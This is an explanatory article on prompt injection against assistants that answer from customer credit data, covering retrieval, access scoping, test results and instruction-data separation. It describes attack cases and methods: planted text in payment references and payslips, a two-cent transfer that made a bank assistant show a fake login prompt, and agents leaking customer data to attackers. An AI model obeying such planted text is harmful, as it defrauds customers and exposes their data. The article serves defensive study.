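# Defences against prompt injection in assistants that answer questions from customer credit data

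## How a credit-data assistant works and where hostile text gets in

A credit-data assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language from a lender's records of its customers' borrowing. A customer might ask it when her next payment is due. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to approve a loan, might ask it which deposits on an applicant's bank statement need explaining. The assistant writes its answers with a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word or word fragment at a time. The assistant is the whole application around that model, including the login, searches, filters and screen.

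Some of the text that goes into the model comes from people the lender has no reason to trust. Anyone who sends a customer money can write the message that goes with the payment, and a loan applicant chooses what is in the documents she uploads. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, judged in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that current defences do not fully protect against it. The available defences keep instructions apart from data, filter what goes into the model, check what comes out, or limit which records the model can reach.

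### The model, the prompt and retrieval

The prompt is the complete text that the model receives before it answers. It usually opens with instructions from the operator, the firm that runs the assistant, followed by the user's question. Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that turn input into output, so they cannot contain this morning's card balance. The assistant has to look up the balance and add it to the prompt.

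Engineers call the lookup retrieval, and the whole technique retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it as a way to combine what a model learned in training with an outside store that a program can search, partly because developers had no good way to update what a model had learned or to show where an answer came from. A lender, whose records change every day, has both problems. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a text generator as turning an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*), with retrieval adding outside knowledge to *x* before the model processes it.

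Security depends a good deal on how the outside knowledge is joined to the rest of the prompt. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write an application of this kind as *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). Here *f* is the model, *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data to work on, and ⊕ joins two strings end to end, so the model receives a single text. A program can add labels to mark where *s* stops and *x* begins, but the labels are part of the same text, and the model has to learn to treat them as boundaries.

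### One question, from login to screen

Suppose a lender runs one assistant for both customers and staff. Customers use it through the lender's app and may ask about their own file. Staff use it through an internal system, and an employee on the credit desk may open many thousands of files. One customer asks the assistant why the lender cut her card limit from $6,000 to $2,500. The lender cut it because she made two late payments in the spring and took out a large new loan from another company. Her account also shows a recent payment of one dollar from a stranger, who filled in the payment reference, the line of free text that accompanies a transfer.

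When a customer logs in, the app checks her identity and ties her customer number to the session. Ordinary program code can then identify who is asking, but the model receives this information only if the program writes it into the prompt. Access scoping, the code that lets the assistant fetch only what the logged-in person may see, also uses the session.

Next the assistant searches, which it can do in two different ways. It usually searches prose, such as help pages, policies and letters, by similarity. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, turns each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which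 approaches 1 as their directions align. A passage headed "credit line decreases" can therefore match a question about a limit cut even though they share almost no words.

*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes this kind of search in a retail bank's assistant. The customer's follow-up questions are often fragments, so the model first uses the conversation to rewrite the fragment as a complete question. The embedding model then encodes that question, and the program compares it with stored banking FAQs, feature descriptions and user guidance.

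Balances and payments are stored in a database, and the assistant needs an exact query to retrieve them. In the running example, the query might retrieve the date, amount and reference of every payment on customer 4417's account since March. Either a programmer wrote the query in advance and the program fills in the customer number from the session, or the model writes the query based on the question. Letting the model write queries allows the assistant to answer more questions, but it also gives anyone who can steer the model some influence over the query. NIST lists running the attacker's own database commands among the possible aims of an attack.

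The two searches also differ in what a stranger must do to get text into the prompt. With similarity search, his text has to resemble the question more closely than competing passages do. A database query returns every row that meets its conditions, whatever else the row contains, so a query for payments sent after March returns his one-dollar payment along with the others.

The program now assembles the prompt from the operator's instructions, the customer's question, a paragraph of the lender's policy on limit reductions, her account record and six months of payments. Everything the program fetched is retrieved text, including the stranger's line. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants, describes the same sequence in banking apps. A customer asks for an overview of her recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, and the model receives them as context.

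The model then generates its answer from the whole prompt, and any part of the prompt can affect any word of the output. If all goes well, the late payments and the new loan shape the answer and the stranger's line does not. Some assistants repeat this process in a loop. The model requests another search, and the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt. Each round can bring in more outside text. NIST calls software built on such a loop an agent.

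Finally, the app displays the answer. Because it appears in the lender's own app, under the lender's name, it is more credible than most emails. If the app turns web addresses into live links, an answer can send the customer to a fake login page. If the app loads images automatically, it may contact an outside server without anyone clicking, and the image's web address can carry details from her file to that server.

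### What a credit file holds and who writes it

A credit file is the information a lender holds or buys about a customer's borrowing. Some of it comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders and sells reports on individuals. A report lists accounts held elsewhere, amounts owed, missed payments, past searches by other lenders, and a score. The lender adds its own balances and payment history, the application form, uploaded documents, complaints and disputes, and staff notes. For a mortgage, the application form alone can be large, as the standard US dataset for it covers identity, employment, assets, debts and the property.

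All of this may pass through one prompt, although the authors of the fields range from the lender's own computers to complete strangers.

| Field | Who writes it | Can an outsider choose its words? |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | The lender's ledger software | No. A payment changes the number, but the field holds only a number |
| Credit score | The bureau's or lender's scoring software | No |
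| Payment reference | Whoever sends the payment | Yes, within the payment system's limits on length and characters |
| Dispute statement | The customer, in her own words | Yes |
| Uploaded payslip | The employer in principle; in practice, whoever made or edited the file | Yes, including text that a human reader cannot see |
| Call note | A member of staff, often summarising what the caller said | Partly. A caller can supply phrases that the employee writes down |

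The payment reference is the easiest way in, because the sender needs neither an account with the lender nor any contact with the customer. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) notes that references on SEPA transfers, the standard euro payments, hold up to 140 characters from a restricted set. That is enough for an instruction of a sentence or two. Blue41 used this route, with a transfer of a cent or two, against the assistant of a European bank. Petkov's *Untrusted Context Belongs in a Tool Call* identifies the bank as Bunq. Blue41 also lists merchant details, support messages and emails as fields that outsiders can write and that an assistant may later retrieve.

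An uploaded document may contain hostile text that a person looking at it doesn't see. Liu and colleagues describe a job applicant who puts white text on a white page. The recruiter sees a normal CV, but the program that converts the PDF to text extracts the hidden words too. The same can happen with a payslip.

A lender cannot simply strip out the free text, because much of what its staff want to know is in it. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, built a test from questions that users had put to a working mortgage assistant: which deposits count as large, for example, or whether the payroll entries match the employers named in the application. The test has 47 questions and 188 cases, and more than half of the cases ask for a list of transactions, which the model must pick out partly by their descriptions. The best model without extra machinery, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1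 of 80.8%, a score that penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones. On the transaction lists, 12 of its 36 errors came from misjudging what a transaction was from its description. So even before anyone attacks, an assistant of this kind makes a fair number of mistakes, and it makes some of them in the very fields that outsiders write. (Tidalwave, a company that employs four of the nine researchers, helped to fund the work.)

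### Legal limits on who may see the data

Credit data comes with legal duties that make a wrong disclosure serious and favour an assistant that fetches little. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (15 U.S.C. 1681b, on govinfo) lists the "permissible purposes" for which a bureau may supply a consumer report. As TransUnion's *Permissible Purpose* quotes it, a bureau may supply reports under the listed circumstances "and no other". One of these is a credit transaction involving the consumer whom the report describes, so a report that a lender bought to review one woman's card limit is not a general resource for answering other people's questions. The US Safeguards Rule, which binds lenders outside the banking regulators' remit, requires controls that limit authorised users to the customer information they need for their duties, and customers to their own information. Its definitions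 count customers as authorised users alongside employees and contractors, and the rule also covers information about other institutions' customers (both texts are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). In the European Union, the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a firm to process personal data only so far as it is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Even without an attack, an assistant that loads a whole credit file to answer a question about a due date is hard to reconcile with that principle.

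### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Liu and colleagues define prompt injection precisely enough to test against. A user wants the application to perform a *target task*, which consists of an instruction *s* and data *x*. An attacker changes the data from *x* to *x̃* so that the model, given *s* ⊕ *x̃*, performs the attacker's *injected task* instead. In the running example, the target task is to use the customer's records to explain why her limit was cut. The attack succeeds if the stranger's payment reference leads the assistant to tell her instead that she must confirm her password at some website to restore her limit.

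Prompt injection means placing an instruction in the model's context (the text of its prompt) so that the model carries out that instruction instead of the target task. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker's text can appear anywhere in the context. NIST allows for an agent that performs the attacker's task as well as the user's. For example, a customer might receive a correct account of her late payments with a false request at the end. She would find this attack harder to recognise than an answer that ignored her question.

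Liu and colleagues' definition assumes an attacker who controls the data but cannot change the instruction. That fits *indirect injection*, in which the injected instruction arrives inside retrieved text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an outsider could plant instructions in "data likely to be retrieved" and so remotely affect other people's sessions. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running unknown code. The person who asks the question has done nothing wrong and is often the one harmed.

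In *direct injection*, the person using the assistant types the injected instruction. A customer might write a message that imitates one from the lender's technical staff and asks for the internal fraud notes on her account. Her case is less clear-cut than the stranger's because users are entitled to give the assistant some instructions, such as asking for a shorter answer or one in Spanish. NIST distinguishes by trust, ranking the application designer's instructions above the user's and treating direct injection as an attempt to add instructions that override the designer's. A typed request is therefore an injection when the person typing it lacks the authority to make it. No filter can determine that from the wording alone, because an employee on the credit desk may be allowed to make a request that a customer may not make in the same words.

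Direct injection mainly threatens what is already in the prompt. NIST notes that a model can reproduce database rows word for word when the designer meant it only to summarise them, sometimes simply because the user asked. Users cannot extract the fraud notes, however they phrase the request, if the notes never enter the prompt and the model cannot fetch them.

The danger of indirect injection depends on who is using the assistant when it retrieves the hostile text. If a customer's session retrieves a payment reference written by a stranger, that session has access to only one person's records. But if a customer writes an instruction into her dispute statement and a credit-desk employee later asks the assistant to summarise the dispute, her instruction enters a session that can open thousands of files she can't open herself. Whether the instruction achieves anything depends on what the model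 can fetch in that session and whether the result can reach her.

### Attack success rate, utility and false positive rate

Researchers judge a defence by three numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant still does correctly with the defence on. For defences that flag suspicious text, the *false positive rate* is the share of clean items they flag by mistake.

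Suppose the lender tests its assistant on 200 ordinary questions about clean files and 50 questions about files where testers have planted an instruction. It runs the test first with no defence, then with an input filter that blocks any question whose retrieved text looks suspicious.

| | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean questions flagged | none | 8 of 200 (false positive rate 4%) |
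| Clean questions answered correctly | 180 of 200 (utility 90%) | 174 of 200 (utility 87%) |
| Planted instructions carried out | 20 of 50 (attack success rate 40%) | 5 of 50 (attack success rate 10%) |

Utility falls by less than the false positive rate because the model would have answered two of the eight blocked questions wrongly anyway. The attacker's success rate can likewise be lower than the filter's false negative rate. The filter might have let through 15 of the 50 planted instructions, a false negative rate of 30%, and the model might then have followed only five of them.

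An assistant that gets 10,000 questions a day, nearly all of them about clean files, and has a false positive rate of 4% turns away about 400 people daily. A low attack success rate can also add up, because a stranger can send more than one payment. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 would work would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a filter that stops one wording will probably stop close copies of it. Even so, the success rate per attempt is different from the success rate per determined attacker, and a published figure means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

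Attacks can also have a low success rate because the model does the injected task badly. Liu and colleagues scored attacks by how well the model performed that task, so a weak model could look safe. They therefore added a second score, which compares the model's output under attack with its output when given the task openly. For their strongest attack, averaged over ten models from 2023, the first score was 0.62 and the second 0.78, so the models had followed the injected instruction more often than the first score suggested.

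## Prompt injection, false data and missing access checks told apart

A customer asks the lender's assistant for the balance on her husband's credit card, and the assistant shows it to her, although he never gave her access. At least four faults could have caused this. She may have planted an instruction in her dispute statement, and the model followed it when the assistant retrieved the statement. She may have argued with the model until it stopped following a rule against revealing other people's finances. A call note in her file may wrongly describe her as a joint account holder, and the model may have relied on it. Or the program may fetch any account that anyone asks about.

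She sees the same answer whichever fault caused it. The lender has to find out which fault it was, because the fix for one often does nothing about the others.

| Failure | What went wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction obeyed | The model followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it | Keeping instructions apart from data; filters on the input or the answer. Access scoping limits the damage |
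| Jailbreak | A user got the model to break a safety rule that it learned in training | Better safety training; filters. Access scoping keeps forbidden records out of reach |
| False data believed | The model repeated an untrue statement from the file | Comparing the statement with a record that its author cannot edit |
| Missing access check | The program fetched a record that the person had no right to see | Access scoping |

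### How the four failures differ

An instruction is a prompt injection when its author has no authority to give it. Indirect injection would stop working if models had complete *instruction-data separation*, meaning that they followed only the operator's and the user's instructions and treated all other text as material to read. Direct injection would still work, because the instruction is in the user's own question, where the model should look for instructions. An input filter may catch either kind, and an output filter may catch the resulting answer.

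In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse whichever company is using it, such as a request for help with stealing someone's identity. Jailbreaks and direct injections both arrive in the user's question, often in similar wording, and one message can be both. They differ in who can repair the broken rule. A lender can rewrite its own prompt in an afternoon, but it usually depends on the developer to retrain the model. Safety training is a weak defence against injection because an injected instruction may break no obvious safety rule. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak might follow a planted instruction to recommend a website.

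A model can repeat a false statement from the file without having received any improper instruction, because its job is to report what the file says. Perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent this, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none. An attacker who wants the assistant to answer the user's own question wrongly can therefore write the wrong answer into the file as though it were a fact. Geng and colleagues found that many defences fail against injections that amount to disinformation of this kind.

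A missing access check is a fault in ordinary code: the program puts a record into the prompt without checking whether the user may see it. The question may be innocent, and the model may summarise the record faithfully. An output filter is unlikely to catch the error unless it can check whose data the session may show, because one customer's balance looks like another's. An instruction in the prompt that forbids disclosure cannot replace the access check either. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary users could extract documents from an assistant's shared store even when its prompt instructed the model to refuse.

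One incident can involve two of these faults. Suppose the instruction in the dispute statement makes the model request the husband's account, and the program returns it. Either better separation or an access check would have prevented the disclosure. The access check is more dependable because it compares customer numbers, so the wording of the instruction doesn't affect the result.

### Three cases that are hard to sort

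A customer's dispute statement might read "this debt was settled, please disregard it". The first half is a claim that may be true. The second half is phrased as an instruction, but the customer probably wrote it for the lender's disputes staff, who would understand it as a request to investigate. If so, she hasn't attempted an injection, but the model can still wrongly follow the request, as it can a hostile instruction.

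Suppose an underwriter asks the assistant for the applicant's total debts. If the assistant leaves the debt out because of the request in the statement, it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority over it. If it lists the debt as settled without checking the ledger, it has accepted an unverified claim. Instruction-data separation addresses the first mistake, and a ledger query addresses the second. A good answer would include the debt and note that it is still open in the ledger and that the customer disputes it. An input filter would be a poor choice because nearly every customer with an honest dispute asks the lender to remove, correct or ignore something. A filter strict enough to block this sentence would also hide many customers' complaints from the staff who handle them.

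The payslip is easier to classify. An applicant earns $4,100 a month and edits the document to read $6,100. The document contains no instruction, and the same forgery would fool a hurried human reader. Defences against prompt injection don't detect it, but the lender can compare the figure with the salary payments on the applicant's bank statements, or ask the employer. If the applicant also adds hidden text that tells the model to report his income as verified, the payslip contains both an injection and a forgery. The lender then has to deal with both, because a filter that removes the hidden text leaves the false $6,100 in place.

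The customer who asks about her husband's account may have used no trick. Her right to see the balance depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether they hold the account jointly or he has given her a power of attorney. The model cannot verify her permission from what she says, so it might turn away a wife who has permission or believe one who doesn't. Code can look up who has rights over the account, and it should do so before any of the husband's data enters the prompt.

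Meta's support assistant gave a public example of this failure in 2026. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, hackers said they had broken into prominent accounts by asking the assistant to change the accounts' email addresses. Their claims coincided with a run of takeovers, including that of the Obama White House account. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such attacks, thought it hardly counted as prompt injection. The hackers had asked openly for what they wanted, and Meta had connected the assistant to the whole account-recovery process. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) adds that, according to the hackers, the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a texted code. That proof comes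 from outside the conversation, so a hacker cannot persuade the assistant to skip it.

### The harm to customers

The same failure can cause quite different harm depending on what the assistant can read and where its output goes.

The assistant can show one customer another customer's data only if the session can reach the other file. When the Dutch bank Bunq launched its AI assistant, Finn, it said that users could ask only about their own finances, according to Tweakers' *Bunq introduceert AI-chatbot Finn voor beantwoorden vragen over financiën*. If code enforces such a limit, neither an injection nor a jailbreak in a customer's session can retrieve someone else's balance, but an employee's session can still reach many files.

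The assistant may also send a customer's own data to somebody else. Access scoping doesn't prevent this, because the customer's session is allowed to read that data. The attacker needs a way to extract it, such as a tool that sends email, a link that the customer follows, or an image that the app loads from the attacker's server. In the bank assistant that Positive Security examined, replies could run as code in the customer's browser, which gave the attacker another way to extract data.

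A third harm is a wrong answer about credit, which can result from an injected instruction, a false record or an ordinary mistake by the model. A customer who relies on the answer may miss a payment or turn down a loan, and may find it hard to recover the loss. Security.NL's *Kifid* describes a complaint to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. Bunq's chatbot had given a customer several ways to stop a direct debit, including moving her money to a savings account. She did so, ran into a limit of two withdrawals a month, and claimed more than €8,000. Kifid rejected the claim because the chatbot had told her she had two withdrawals left that month, and she had not shown that its advice was wrong or incomplete. The ruling does not settle who would pay if a third party's text had made the advice false.

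Finally, the assistant may display a phishing message, a request that impersonates the bank in order to steal login details or money. In a late 2023 case that involved no AI assistant, a Bunq customer followed a link in an email that appeared to come from the bank and entered her details on a fake site. A caller posing as a Bunq employee then got her security code, and the thieves took €50,000. Security.NL's *Bunq moet slachtoffer van bankhelpdeskfraude 35.000 euro vergoeden* reports that Kifid ordered the bank to repay €35,000 and that Bunq lost its appeal. Those thieves had to make an outside email look like the bank's, whereas a phishing message produced by the assistant would appear in the bank's real app.

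### A two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed how a stranger could place such a message there. Their company, Blue41, tested the assistant for Bunq, which a later version of the case study calls only "a leading European bank". The testers sent €0.02 to an account with an injected instruction in the transfer description. When the account holder asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions, the answer included a request to log in again that looked like a genuine security check.

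The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone and did not have to persuade her to install anything. The assistant could also mention her real transactions, which makes a false message much more convincing. The attack worked against a large bank's assistant in a controlled demonstration, but Blue41 gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how often the attack would work.

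Bunq already had filters. Vissers and Van hamme explain that a crude injection would have triggered them, but the testers wrote theirs to blend in with ordinary transaction data. Read on its own, the description gave little sign of its purpose. It caused harm only once the assistant had placed it in a prompt and written an answer from it. A filter that checks each field separately will have trouble detecting such text.

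An access check would not have helped either, because the customer was entitled to see all the records the assistant fetched, including the two-cent transfer. The ledger was also accurate, since the transfer took place and carried that description. The failure occurred because the assistant treated the description as an instruction.

Blue41 says that it discussed several fixes with the bank:

- giving the assistant fewer transaction fields that outsiders can write
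- separating data from instructions clearly
- restricting links in its answers
- monitoring its behaviour for unusual output

Blue41 and the bank then confirmed that the bank's fixes had closed the vulnerability. The case study does not specify which fixes the bank adopted or how much each contributed.

The program can leave out payment descriptions when a customer asks for her total spending in March. If she asks what a particular payment was for, however, the assistant may need the description to answer. Restricting links stops the assistant from sending her to a fake login page, but a false message could still give her a telephone number to call. Blue41 therefore also advises banks to stop assistants from freely asking for passwords and other login details.

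Blue41 sells monitoring software for AI assistants, and its case study ends with an invitation to potential clients. This is a reason to be cautious about its recommendation to buy monitoring, though not to doubt its demonstration. Blue41 argues plausibly that a compromised assistant often starts to behave differently, for example by adding outside links, but it provides no measurements. The customer may also have read the message before a monitor raises an alarm, unless the system holds answers back until it has checked them.

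### Personal data leaked by a test banking agent

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an injection could get a customer's own data out of a bank. The researchers built an agent for a fictitious bank and planted text in the records it read, telling it to email the customer's data to an attacker. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents. The banking part has 11 tools (functions the model can call) and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill or changing an address.

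The test combined each task with four versions of the attacker's request. One asked for ordinary personal data such as the account balance and address, one asked for the password alone, and the other two asked for the password plus one or two other items. The test covered six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4. An attack counted as a success if any of the personal data leaked. On average, attacks succeeded in around 20% of these test cases, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 40%.

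Whether the models complied depended heavily on the kind of data requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up data in 93% of cases when the request left out the password, but only Llama 4 ever complied when the request was for the password alone. Models often refused to reveal the password but disclosed the balance in the same reply. Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably explains this caution. If so, the results show that injection can succeed without jailbreaking, because the models followed the attacker's instruction while still keeping their own rule about passwords. However, some models were more likely to reveal the password when asked for other data alongside it, and four of the six leaked it at least occasionally when asked for two extra items. The rule offers a lender little protection anyway, because most of a credit file consists of balances and payment records, few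 of which look as secret as a password.

The scoring may overstate how much data reached the attacker. The code the researchers printed for a broader version of the attack counts an item as leaked if it appears in either the model's answer or the record of its tool calls. Some of their sample replies only state the balance, which does the customer no harm if she alone sees it. The figures are therefore better evidence that the models responded to the planted request than that the data left the bank.

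The team then wrote 32 more tasks with the help of language models, for a total of 48. The new list includes questions about a loan's next due date and the customer's credit score, so it is closer to the work of a credit-data assistant. They put the average success rate on it at about 15%. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 20%, because that average covered six models and this one covers only GPT-4o. In their detailed results, the rate for GPT-4o without defences rose from 7.8% on the short list to 11.4% on the long one. They do not explain why the second figure is below the 15% in their summary. Requests for account information were among the most vulnerable tasks, perhaps because a planted request to retrieve data resembles what the user has just asked for.

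They also tested four simple defences on GPT-4o, one at a time. The first puts markers, called delimiters, around retrieved text and tells the model to ignore commands between them. The second repeats the user's request after every tool call. The third is a detector, a small model trained to recognise injections, which stops the task when it finds one. The fourth is a tool filter, which has the model select only the tools the task requires before it starts work. The utility figures in the table come from runs without an attack.

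| Defence on GPT-4o | Utility, 16 tasks | Attack success, 16 tasks | Utility, 48 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

The detector nearly eliminated the attacks, but it also stopped the agent from completing a large share of its legitimate work, so a bank could hardly offer it to customers in that form. Delimiters reduced utility by about eight points with almost no benefit. Repeating the request appeared to stop every attack on the short list but severely reduced utility. On the long list, it reduced utility only a little and was mediocre at stopping attacks. Such large differences are a reason to be cautious about small tests. Sixteen tasks with four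 requests each make 64 combinations, so a success rate of 7.8% corresponds to about five successful attacks if each combination ran once.

The tool filter did best on the longer list, where it cut attack success to 1% without reducing utility. An agent that has set aside its email tool cannot email anything to an attacker. But the result wouldn't apply to the Bunq case, because the assistant there needed only to read transactions and write an answer, and the harm came from the answer itself.

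These were static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence. An attacker who could watch a defence at work and revise the attack might succeed more often. In one of the team's side experiments, attacks that correctly named both the customer and the model succeeded in 16.8% of cases, compared with 12.7% for attacks that named neither. Someone who sends a bank transfer will often know the customer's name. Newer models have since replaced all six that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, so a lender should not rely on these percentages instead of testing the model it uses now.

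### Customers who attack the assistant

The customer was the victim in both the Bunq demonstration and the test bank. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, studied customers who try to get things a company doesn't want to give them. Zhang set up ten customer-service roles, including one at a bank, and wrote 100 messages that pressed for unauthorised discounts, refunds or private records. Some senders claimed to be managers, and others told the model to forget its rules. The messages therefore mix direct injections against the company's policy with attempts to jailbreak the model's own privacy rules.

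Five models each replied once to every message. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then graded the replies from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted a grade of 4 or 5 as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded in roughly 13% to 17% of cases against the bank assistant, about 56% against the airline assistant, and only a few per cent against the healthcare portal, which was among the most resistant. The 100 messages were spread over ten roles, so the bank's figure is based on about ten messages and its exact rank means little.

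Success rates also varied by model. After adjusting for the role and the grader, Zhang estimated them at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did clearly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, so a lender cannot assume that a newer model will resist its customers better.

None of these assistants could retrieve records or use tools, which limits what the results show about assistants that use credit data. A reply scored 4 if the model agreed to hand over private records but admitted that it had no access to them. A lender with working access scoping could disregard that reply, because the customer would receive no data. But a promise to waive a fee or restore a credit limit does harm as soon as the customer relies on it, and access scoping cannot prevent this because the assistant can make the promise without retrieving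 anything. The lender has to check such a promise against its own records of its decisions before the customer sees the answer. Zhang also stopped after the first reply, whereas a real customer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again.

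## Keeping instructions and data apart in the prompt and in the model

The two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer caused damage because the model treated a line of data as an instruction. Databases once had a very similar weakness. Programmers know how to remove it, so a lender's engineers may expect the same remedy to work for a language model.

Suppose the lender's app has a box where a customer can search her payments by payee. A badly written program pastes whatever she types into the text of a database query. If she types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, in place of a name, the database may run it and return other people's records. Security engineers call this SQL injection. The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it, roughly "find payments on account 4417 to the payee ___", and sends her text separately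 to fill the blank. The database settles what the command is before it processes the value, so no value can change the command. If she types SQL, the database searches for a payee with that text as its name.

### Why a model has no parameterised query

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against carrying this comparison over to language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025, makes the case for the agency, where he is a technical director. His argument has four premises:

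1. A database engine handles commands and values differently. It carries out commands, and it stores values or uses them in a query.
2. Parameterised queries work because the engine enforces this difference whatever the value contains.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the text so far.
4. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking the data for it, therefore lays a distinction over a mechanism that doesn't have one.

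David C concludes, without claiming to have proved it, that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. For example, a customer's dispute statement could steer an assistant that a credit-desk employee is using. David C still thinks marking the data is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but he wants ordinary code to limit what the system can do when the marking fails. He also says that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

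Some researchers think the fault lies in how engineers have built the models so far. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) places prompt injection in a long line of similar faults. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600-hertz tone down the same line as the caller's voice, so people could get free calls by playing the tone into the handset. Phone companies fixed this by separating the signals from the speech, much as parameterised queries later separated commands from values. On this view, language models are vulnerable because their interface accepts a single string, and the natural solution is an interface with one input for instructions and another for data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) challenges the third premise more directly by altering the model itself so that every token of data carries a mark from the first layer onwards.

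The third premise is therefore true of ordinary models but not of every model that someone could build. Another difficulty is that the assistant has to understand a payment reference to tell the customer what the payment was for, whereas a database can search for a payee without understanding the name. The reference must therefore pass through the same network that follows instructions. Code can guarantee which text carries the label "data", but how the model treats the label depends on training, which produces tendencies that researchers can measure but can't so far prove to hold for every input. Chen and Piet's team aimed for a system that would never execute an instruction in the data "under any conditions", but their strongest attack still succeeded in more than half of test cases. Results like this support David C's position for present models, though they don't rule out a better design.

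### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave instruction-data separation a formal definition. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and data *x*, which returns a probability for each possible answer. They add a probe *z*, a short request that could go into either input. The separation score is

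sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *z* ⊕ *x*), *g*(*s* ⊕ *z*, *x*) ) ]

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, ⊕ joins two texts as before, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that joins its inputs into one string receives the same text whether the probe is in the instruction or the data, so D and the score are both zero. A model gets a high score if it answers the probe when it is in the instruction but only processes it as text when it is in the data.

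Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a *witness*, a word that will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe and almost certainly won't otherwise. For a probe that asks what a group of crows is called, the witness is "murder". If the model is told to judge the mood of a product review that contains this question, "murder" in the output shows that the model treated part of the data as an instruction.

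The practical score covers only the probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. It is the share of those probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and 30 of those 80 in the data as well, its separation score is 50/80, or 62.5%. Its utility, which here means the share of all probes it answers when they are in the instruction, is 80%.

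The researchers built a set of 9,160 such cases, called SEP, and tested nine models. With a plain prompt, scores ran from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. They then tried three remedies: the best of several hand-written prompts, a string of up to 20 tokens found by automatic search, and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. These are the averages for the seven models whose weights (another name for the parameters) are public:

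| Remedy | Separation score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically found string | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning separated instructions from data well, but it reduced Llama-2's utility from 83.3% to 16.5%. Changing only the prompt's wording raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8% to 95.3% and also raised its utility, though GPT-4 had helped to generate the test cases and may have had an unfair advantage. Even with the improved wording, it answered hundreds of probes in text that it had been told only to process.

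Within a model family, the larger or newer model usually scored worse at separating instructions from data, perhaps because it was capable enough to do both tasks at once. The plain-prompt scores slightly understate how well models can separate the two, because the test put the data where a user's message normally goes and developers train models to answer users. The probes are harmless questions, so a high score shows that a model ignores stray requests but not that it would resist a deliberate attack.

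### Marking the payment reference in the prompt

The simplest defences change only the prompt, so the lender can use them with any model. Suppose the stranger's one-dollar payment carries the harmless reference "rent May flat 12". The program has to include this text in the prompt and tell the model not to obey it.

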